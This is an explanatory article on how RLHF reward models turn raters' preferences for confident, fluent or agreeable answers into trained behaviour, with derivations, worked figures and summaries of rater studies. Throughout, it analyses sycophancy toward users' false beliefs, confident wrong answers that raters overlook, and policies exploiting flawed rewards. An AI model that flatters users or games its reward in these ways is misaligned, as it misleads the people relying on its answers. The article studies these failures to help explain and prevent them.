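# How reward models score confidence, coherence and the absence of user rejection, and what that does to a language model's answers

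## What a reward model is and what its score measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a numerical score. Training then changes the language model in whatever way raises its scores. Developers adopted the method because much of what people want from a chatbot is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. However, a single score has to represent everything people want. If smooth prose or a confident tone raises that score, training will produce more of both, whether or not the answers become more accurate.

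### From demonstrations to a score

InstructGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI published the details of how it was made. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page. They hired 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

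Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each prompt in a dataset of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the one the person preferred. The reward model learns from these pairs to predict which output a labeler would choose. It is usually a language model itself. Developers often take the fine-tuned model and add a layer that outputs a single number for the response (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

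Reinforcement learning begins once the reward model has been trained. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, who had judged other answers earlier.

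A policy that chased the score without restraint could end up writing text unlike anything the contractors had ever ranked. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, lightly simplified, training maximises the average over prompts x and sampled responses y of

r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. The bracket compares how probable the response is now with how probable it was then. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a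 few high-scoring answers. A smaller β means stronger optimisation, and an exact formula for the best policy shows how much stronger.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference labels contain no scores. A labeler says that answer A beats answer B, and nobody ever says that A deserves a 7. To get from choices to numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

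P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

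Take two answers that match in everything except that one opens with "I'm not sure, but", and suppose that raters choose the unhedged one 70% of the time. Call the difference in score d. The average loss on these pairs is

−0.7 · ln σ(d) − 0.3 · ln(1 − σ(d))

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7. Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Had raters split evenly, the fitted gap would be zero; at 90% it would be about 2.2. So a mild, unremarkable lean among raters becomes a fixed bonus for leaving out the hedge, and the bonus then applies to every answer the reward model treats as similar.

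Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit these raters perfectly, and so do scores of 100.85 and 100. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels in the subtraction, so the labels cannot determine what it should be. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Training therefore does not depend on the constant, and developers commonly shift the scores so that they average zero.

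If a reward model gives a 3 to an answer about tax law and a 1 to a poem, that does not show that the tax answer is better, because no rater compared the two. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the same limit from classical results on choice models, in which comparisons are meaningful only between items that the training comparisons connect. The sound way to test whether a reward model favours some property is to measure the reward gap, which is the average difference in score between responses with the property and responses without it, on the same prompts.

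OpenAI did something close to this when its models started mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, which the company had designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, an effect nobody had intended.

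*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's limits that it doesn't allow ties and that it compresses every dimension of quality into one number. Both limits apply to the hedging example. A rater who finds the two answers equally good still has to pick one, and a slight preference in wording may then decide the label. The 70% preference for the unhedged answer could mean that every rater leans slightly towards it, or that seven in ten always choose it and three in ten never do. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases.

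How much harm a confidence bonus of 0.85 can do depends on the size of the bonus for correctness. Suppose, for illustration, that the two bonuses add up. If raters pick the correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time when both are worded with equal confidence, the bonus for correctness is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a hedged correct answer still outscores an unhedged wrong one. If the question is harder and raters pick the correct answer only 60% of the time, the bonus for correctness falls to about 0.41, while the bonus for confidence stays at 0.85. The unhedged wrong answer then scores 0.44 higher, and the model predicts that raters will choose it 61% of the time.

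### Approval and correctness

A standard reward model takes the text of a prompt and a response and returns a score. It does not look anything up or check outcomes, such as whether the code ran or the patient recovered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading the score as the probability that a response is correct, and says that getting such a probability requires fitting a separate calibration step.

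Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human labels record approval, so the reward model learns approval, and the policy can exploit cases where something looks better than it is. Their clearest example is an earlier experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object, because annotators could not distinguish this from grasping at that angle. Casper and colleagues think a policy can exploit a confident tone in a wrong answer in a similar way.

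The score can still reflect whether an answer is true, because raters mark down the errors they notice and the reward model, which inherits a language model's knowledge, can learn to do the same. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, though some of that gain may come from the demonstrations rather than the reward. The score probably tracks correctness about as well as the raters could judge it, and beyond that reflects whatever else influenced them. Ouyang and colleagues also say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values".

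### The properties, and how they come apart

Confidence is the first feature besides correctness that might influence a rater, and it can show in an answer's wording in three ways. The answer may lack hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "possibly". It may contain strengtheners, such as "I'm certain that". Or it may state a level of confidence, such as "90% sure", which researchers call verbalised confidence. These features can occur separately. For example, "It is lower" has no hedge but also no strengthener. Only a stated level allows a direct test of calibration, which checks whether answers labelled 90% are right nine times in ten. Hedging does not in itself make an answer better. Ouyang and colleagues count long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes, and a rater is right to mark such answers down.

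In everyday use, "coherent" refers to two qualities that need separate names, fluency and logical coherence. Fluency is how well a text reads, which depends on its grammar, its idiom and how familiar its phrasing is. Researchers can approximate it by typicality, the probability that the reference policy assigns to the text. Logical coherence is whether the text's statements are consistent with one another and its conclusion follows from them. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a language model of that name, treats logical inconsistencies, factual inaccuracies and language disfluencies as different types of error. This division is right because a text can contain any one of them without the others.

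Agreement means endorsing what the user has said or implied. It is sycophancy only when the view is false or unsound. Flattery is praise for the user or their question. It often accompanies sycophancy but can occur without it. Presentation covers length, lists, headings and tone, which an editor could change without altering any claim.

Absence of user rejection means that the user doesn't react to the response with a thumbs-down, complaint, correction or repeated request. Unlike confidence and coherence, it depends on what happens after the reward model scores the response. The reward model can at most estimate its probability from the text, and only if the training data included such reactions, as it does when a developer uses feedback from users of a deployed model.

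Suppose a user writes, "Water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain than at sea level, doesn't it?" It does not. Air pressure falls with height, and the boiling point falls with it. Four possible answers:

- A: "I'm not sure, but I think it boils at a lower temperature up there, because the air pressure is lower."
- B: "Yes, exactly! Two facts explain it: (1) mountain air is thin; (2) thin air definitely raises the boiling point."
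- C: "Air pressure drops as you climb, and water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. So yes, the boiling point is higher on a mountain."
- D: "No, is lower. Air on mountain push less, so water boil at less hot."

| Answer | Correct | Confident | Fluent | Logically coherent | Agrees with user | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | no | plain |
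| B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | numbered points, warm tone |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | yes | plain |
| D | yes | yes | no | yes | no | plain |

B lacks only truth. Its conclusion follows from its premises, but one of them is false. C reads as smoothly as B but contradicts itself within two sentences, which a rater in a hurry could miss. D is correct, confident and soundly argued, but written in broken English. In this example, the answers that agree with the user are exactly the wrong ones, but only because the user started from a mistake. If the user had guessed correctly, the agreeable answers would have been true.

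A user who already believes the wrong thing has little reason to reject B and some reason to argue with A or D. The user may discover the mistake months later, when lentils cooked at altitude come out half-cooked. By then the conversation is over and nobody reports the error, so silence after B would look the same as silence after a good answer.

Real answers are harder to sort than these because their properties tend to occur together. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which people compared answers from 21 language models. In their analysis, the reward models' performance depended most on which language model had written an answer, although the input never included its name. The reward models had only each language model's writing habits to distinguish it by, and those habits combine length, tone, layout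 and much else. To measure how confidence alone affects a score, an experimenter has to vary the confidence and keep the other properties the same.

### Learned reward models in current training

In 2026, human preference is one of several sources of reward. Developers prefer to have a program check the result where possible, for example by checking whether the final answer matches or the tests pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible, because a learned reward is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

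A reward can also come from a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria for a response. A judge, usually another language model, scores the response on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of these scores. Unlike a preference label, which records only which answer won, the scores show which criteria an answer met, but they still depend on a judge reading text.

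The older design, in which a reward model learns to give each response a single score, has become less common. DeepSeek dropped it for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and uses rubric-guided data with a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation before giving a verdict. In DeepSeek's version, the policy itself is the judge, and the company needs only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* keeps learned outcome scores but combines them with fixed rules and generative judges, because the learned scores are efficient and steady but easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns, while generative judges are harder to exploit this way but vary more from one verdict to the next.

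Newer generative reward models still learn from human comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a generative reward model whose training data included people's choices between chatbot answers. The model analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores and ranks them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative judge trained on preference pairs with nearly the same log-sigmoid loss as the older scalar models.

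NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) gives an idea of how much of a model's training relies on a reward model. During reinforcement learning, either an automatic verifier or a reward model scores each sample, depending on the task. For the Super model, NVIDIA also trains several specialist teachers and distils them into one student. The chat teacher's training is mostly RLHF. Its reward model compares every response with a fixed answer from another company's model and averages the scores over a rubric. This teacher accounts for 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second.

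## How a preference in the reward changes the distribution of answers

A reward model's preference for confident or agreeable answers affects users only through training, which makes some answers more probable and others less. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how much a given preference would change a language model's answers if training went perfectly. Small preferences can have very large effects in that calculation, though real training only approximates the exact solution.

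### The best policy under the KL penalty

The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

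A short proof appears in the work of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Now take any policy π, average this expression over its answers, and subtract the penalty β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

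The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest when π is π*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. They show that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

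An answer with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training, because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. This rules out very little in principle, since language models give almost every text some tiny probability. But this kind of training only reweights answers the model could already give, so if a model flatters its users after training, flattering answers already had some probability before it.

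Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two consequences from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, whatever the value of β. When the rewards differ, the probability ratio changes exponentially with the difference in reward.

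### Worked numbers for a constant gap

Suppose a user states a false belief, 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with it, and every agreeing answer outscores every other answer by the same gap. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, and training multiplies them by exp(gap/β). The last column shows the same calculation for a reference policy that agrees only 1% of the time.

| Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Share starting at 30% | Share starting at 1% |
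|---|---|---|---|
| −β | 0.37 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| β | 2.7 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 2β | 7.4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 5β | 148 | 98% | 60% |

A reward gap of β in favor of a fault makes it the model's most common response if it was already fairly frequent, but barely changes how often it appears if it was rare. A gap of 5β makes even a rare fault the most common response.

The effect of a reward gap depends on its size relative to β. If raters choose the unhedged answer 70% of the time, the fitted gap is about 0.85. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by exp(0.85), or about 2.3, which is 70/30. A reference policy that hedges half its answers would end up hedging 30% of them, matching the raters' own split. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is (70/30)^10, or about 4,800, and the same policy would hedge roughly one answer in 4,800, even though the raters still choose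 the hedged answer 30% of the time.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies. Doubling all the scores in the hedging example widens the gap to 1.7, so at β = 1 the odds rise by a factor of 5.4 instead of 2.3. A benchmark that counts only how often a reward model picks the better answer would give both versions the same accuracy.

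### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real reward models don't give every agreeing answer the same bonus. Shapira and colleagues handle the general case with a theorem about any measurable property of an answer. Their β stands for the strength of optimisation, so it is 1/β in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues. In that notation, let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the answer's weight. Then

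change in the property's share = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z

The covariance, taken over the reference policy's answers, is positive when answers with the property have above-average weight. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the exponential weight. For a yes-or-no property with starting share p, the formula becomes

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the property and m₀ the average weight of the rest. For the case of 30% and a gap of β, this is 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, which matches the table.

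When β is large compared with the differences in reward, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

p · (1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

and its direction depends only on whether the average reward gap is positive. This is why the gap is worth measuring. One can sample answers from a model before training, score them, and predict which behaviours the first steps of optimisation will increase. Shapira and colleagues did this for agreement with false beliefs and found a positive gap on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The approximation gives 51% where the exact answer is 54%, but at a gap of 4β it predicts a share of 114%, so it is useful only for small changes.

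The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always answers one way. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference policy with confident knowledge, independent of what the user thinks, is effectively protected from amplification, but this holds only in the weak regime. Under strong optimisation, (m₁ − m₀)/Z can grow large enough to make up for a small p. At β = 0.1, raising agreement from 1% to 60% takes a reward gap of 5β, or only 0.5, which a 62:38 split among raters would produce.

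### Rare, very high scores

When optimisation is strong, even the sign of the average gap can fail to predict which answers become more common. Answers are weighted exponentially by score, so a few with extreme scores can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 apart from a small fraction with a very high score. Agreement has the higher average, so it becomes more common at first, but corrections overtake it as optimisation gets stronger.

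Suppose the model again starts from 30% agreement, every agreeing answer scores 1, and 1% of corrections score 5 while the others score 0. On average, agreeing answers score 0.95 higher than corrections. The last column swaps the roles, so every correction scores 1, and 1% of agreeing answers score 5 while the others score 0.

| β | Agreement, if 1% of corrections score 5 | Agreement, if 1% of agreeing answers score 5 |
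|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 93% |

The swapped case is more worrying for anyone who audits a reward model. On average, this reward model penalises agreement by 0.95, and mild training reduces agreement. But at β = 0.5 the language model agrees with the false belief 93% of the time, and nearly all of those answers come from the 0.3% of the original answers that got the extreme score. An audit of a few hundred samples might include one such answer or none.

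### The best-of-N version

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy at all, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. Answer y wins if each of the other N − 1 draws scores lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The theorem for this case is

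change in the property's share = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

Unlike the formula for training, this one describes the actual procedure exactly, provided no two answers tie for first place. It depends only on how the answers rank, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change the result.

If every agreeing answer outscores every other answer, best-of-4 raises agreement from 30% to 76%, because all four answers fail to agree only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The effect can also reverse as N grows. In the example where 1% of agreeing answers score 5 and the other 99% score 0, best-of-4 cuts agreement to 2%, but best-of-100 brings it back to 26% and best-of-1,000 raises it to 95%, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare answers that score 5.

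Shapira and colleagues checked the predicted direction with real reward models. As N grew, agreement became more frequent on prompts where they had measured a positive average gap and less frequent where the gap was negative.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The 70:30 example assumed that raters lean the same way on every pair. In practice their lean varies from pair to pair, and the reward gap depends on how these leans average out. Only mixed pairs matter for this, meaning pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt as

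B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, the average reward gap equals B. A uniform 70% preference gives a gap of 0.85, as before.

Because B averages log-odds, not wins, it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of mixed comparisons, but B is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−3.89), or about −0.10. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at win rates arbitrarily close to 100%.

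Despite the negative average gap, training at β = 1 raises the share of answers that agree from 30% to about 44%. Training removes the fawning answers, which lower the average, and makes the mild ones, which outscore corrections by 0.85, more common. In this example, agreement falls only if β is above roughly 17, where training hardly changes the model. The average gap is therefore a good guide to the effect of training when scores within each group are similar, but a poor one when a group mixes high-scoring answers with very low-scoring ones.

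Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that case, in which the gap is at least B minus an allowance for the model's error. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, the allowance is the average error divided by 0.09. With B at 0.85, an average error of 3 percentage points lowers the guaranteed gap to about 0.51, and above roughly 7.6 points the gap is no longer guaranteed to be positive. The fitted gap can even have the opposite sign to B, as in their example with four answers, where B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

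The bias is towards whatever the user believes. It can be positive on prompts that take opposite sides of the same question, so balancing a dataset between the two sides doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it.

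### Typical wording

Fluency and familiarity come in degrees, so they need a slightly different treatment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators systematically prefer familiar text and that this preference helps cause mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to give nearly the same answer every time. They measure familiarity by typicality, taken here as a log probability, and write the reward as

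r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is how useful the answer really is, α is the weight on typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Put this reward into the formula for the best policy. The typicality term contributes exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref that was already in the formula gives

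π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

When two answers are equally useful, only the power changes their ratio. If the reference policy gives them in the ratio 60:40, they stay at 60:40 without a typicality bonus, however strong the optimisation. With α/β = 4, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the split is about 88:12. With α/β = 9, it is about 98:2.

Typicality can also outweigh correctness. Suppose a wrong answer in familiar phrasing is ten times as probable under the reference policy as a correct answer in unusual phrasing. If α = 0.5, the wrong answer gets a typicality bonus of 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15. On the hard question where raters pick the correct answer only 60% of the time, correctness adds 0.41 to the reward. At β = 1, training on correctness alone would reduce the wrong answer's lead from 10:1 to about 6.7:1, but including the typicality bonus increases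 it to about 21:1.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α for real raters from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the estimate is clearly above zero, at 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base does.

The value 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent, because the regression used the average log probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). At β = 0.1 and 200 tokens, that is about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 were inserted directly, and a 60:40 split stays at about 60:40.

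A per-token preference can still change a policy substantially when answers differ a lot in style. In the Llama estimate, one standard deviation more typicality multiplies the odds that raters find an answer more helpful by 1.42. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in the trained policy by about 33. The evidence therefore supports a push towards conventional wording, but it does not establish that the push is strong enough to eliminate one of two similarly worded answers.

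Mode collapse can also happen without a typicality bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues trace it to the objective itself, because at a small enough β any difference in reward concentrates the probability on a few answers. At β = 0.001, a value they use as an example, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about 22,000. The two explanations are compatible, because typicality matters most where answers tie on everything else, and the objective alone would leave the original proportions of those answers unchanged.

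### How closely real training follows the formula

All these results describe the policy that training would reach if it solved the problem exactly and used a reward model that was fitted to unlimited data and then held fixed. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Exact optimisation is the least realistic assumption. A multiplier of 4,800 applies at the optimum, and a run may stop long before reaching it. The formula also includes answers that training may never sample. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, so an answer that turns up once in a million samples would probably never have received a score. This limits the damage from rare, very high scores, at least until the policy changes enough to produce such answers more often.

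Some popular algorithms don't aim at the exponential formula in the first place. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this procedure settles. For large groups,

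π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − r̄) / (β · σ))

where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the reward under the trained policy. Higher-scoring answers still gain, but by a different function, and the effective penalty is β times σ. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens with it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives the agreeable one 30% of the time. Raters prefer that answer by 51:49, which is a reward gap of 0.04. Let β also be 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library. The exponential formula raises the agreeable answer's share to 54%. GRPO raises it to 99.9%, and would do the same for any positive gap, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. If the answers also differed in correctness, the standard deviation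 would be larger and a small bonus for wording would matter less. The prompts most at risk are therefore those whose answers are otherwise about equally good.

A similar covariance result holds for GRPO. Rearranging the equation above shows that a property's share changes by Cov_π(g, r) / (β · σ), with the covariance now taken over the trained policy's answers. Both methods amplify whatever correlates with higher reward, although the amounts can be very different.

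The KL penalty is also hard to apply exactly, because nobody can compute the divergence over all possible texts. Algorithms instead estimate it from sampled answers, then either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that training minimises. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this choice changes what the model is trained to do. The simplest estimate gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward, but in the loss its gradient averages zero, so on average there is no penalty. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss, and that estimate's gradient is biased, so training does not optimise the intended objective. Two developers who both report β = 0.05 may therefore be training towards different policies.

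In Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, training was stable with the correct version of the penalty and produced better models than the biased versions did. Training was also stable with GRPO's biased version, but with others it became unstable or collapsed. Because the problems had checkable answers, the experiments show how the penalty behaves but not how human preferences spread.

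When data are limited, the reward contains estimation errors as well as the raters' bias. More comparisons would make a fitted gap of 0.85 more precise without bringing it closer to zero. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) makes the same distinction for typicality: a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' preference for conventional text, whereas finite-sample error shrinks as data accumulate. Limited data matter most for extreme scores, because a reward model that has seen few examples of some kind of answer may greatly overrate it, and strong optimisation favours overrated answers.

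The reward also often changes during development. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy is its own judge, so updating the policy may also change the scores. Developers also retrain reward models and repeat the whole procedure, sometimes using the newly trained policy as the next reference policy. If the reward and β stay the same, two such rounds have the same effect as one round with half the β, because the second round's penalty measures drift from the policy trained in the first. With a reward gap of β, the first round raises agreement from 30% to 54%, and the second raises it to 76%.

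## What human raters choose when they compare answers

The worked examples so far assumed that raters choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one 70% of the time. Studies of real labels have mostly found weaker preferences. It is also hard to tell what the raters were responding to, because confident answers usually differ from hesitant ones in more than tone and are often more likely to be right.

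### Hedges and strengtheners

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges and strengtheners in four preference datasets behind a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The labels were mildly biased against hedges and did not favour emphatic wording. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. The researchers had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but these were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened ones. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

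Another experiment in the same study suggests why "I'm certain" gives an answer no advantage over a plain statement: the plain statement already sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a strengthener, and about as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

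The bias against hedges implies a much smaller reward gap than the 0.85 in the earlier examples. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the gap is 0.18, and if it means a ratio of 1 to 1.09, the gap is 0.09. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially hedges half its answers would end up hedging 14% of them in the first case and 30% in the second. Both are large drops, but a 70% preference would reduce hedging to one answer in 4,800.

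The three pairwise figures also don't fit on a single scale. Raters preferred strengthened texts to hedged ones by 8%, even though both kinds lost to plain text equally often. If scores depended only on these markers, the two kinds would have equal scores and raters would split evenly between them. Noise could explain some of the gap, but the texts probably also differed in other ways that mattered to raters.

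Raters may prefer confident answers because those answers are more often correct. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine language models, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. If raters ignored wording, picked the right answer 80% of the time when only one was right, and otherwise chose at random, they would choose a strengthened answer over a hedged one 56% of the time at those accuracy rates. The datasets show a weaker preference than that. Nobody knows how accurate the hedged texts in the datasets were, but raters with no dislike of hedging could have produced these labels. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of its labels may not reflect human choices.

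Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on such labels may learn to penalise hedges, even in correct answers, because hedges are easier to detect than errors.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that people may not dislike uncertainty in every form. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal representations into separate features, to find what distinguishes preferred answers. One feature was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes rather than on flexibility or embracing uncertainty. Human raters chose answers with this feature less often, while three language models acting as judges chose them more often. This evidence is limited because the feature combines several qualities, and an answer can recommend living with uncertainty without expressing doubt about its own claims.

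### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

To find out whether a confident tone makes raters miss mistakes, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd-workers marked errors in a total of 1,500 outputs, which also included a baseline and versions in simpler or more complex language. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for each type of error. These are the rates of factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused:

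| Instruction to the model | Error rate, crowd-workers | Error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but crowd-workers reported errors less than a third as often in the authoritative ones as in the cautious ones. The crowd-workers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and 9% of it for authoritative ones.

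The instructions affected the length of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains their lower true error rate but not why crowd-workers reported more errors in them. The study is weaker where it relies on the researchers' own checks, which Hosking and colleagues acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. Even so, the difference is large, and this is the best evidence among these studies that confident wording leads raters to miss mistakes.

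A separate group of raters scored the outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5. Their scores correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive a third group rated the same outputs. Hosking and colleagues don't claim to know whether raters like assertiveness or good answers sound more assertive.

An earlier experiment with 900 outputs measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request lowered it much less. Crowd-workers had marked the errors used in this analysis, so it shows that even mistakes some people noticed had little effect on the scores other people gave, and mistakes that everybody missed could have had none.

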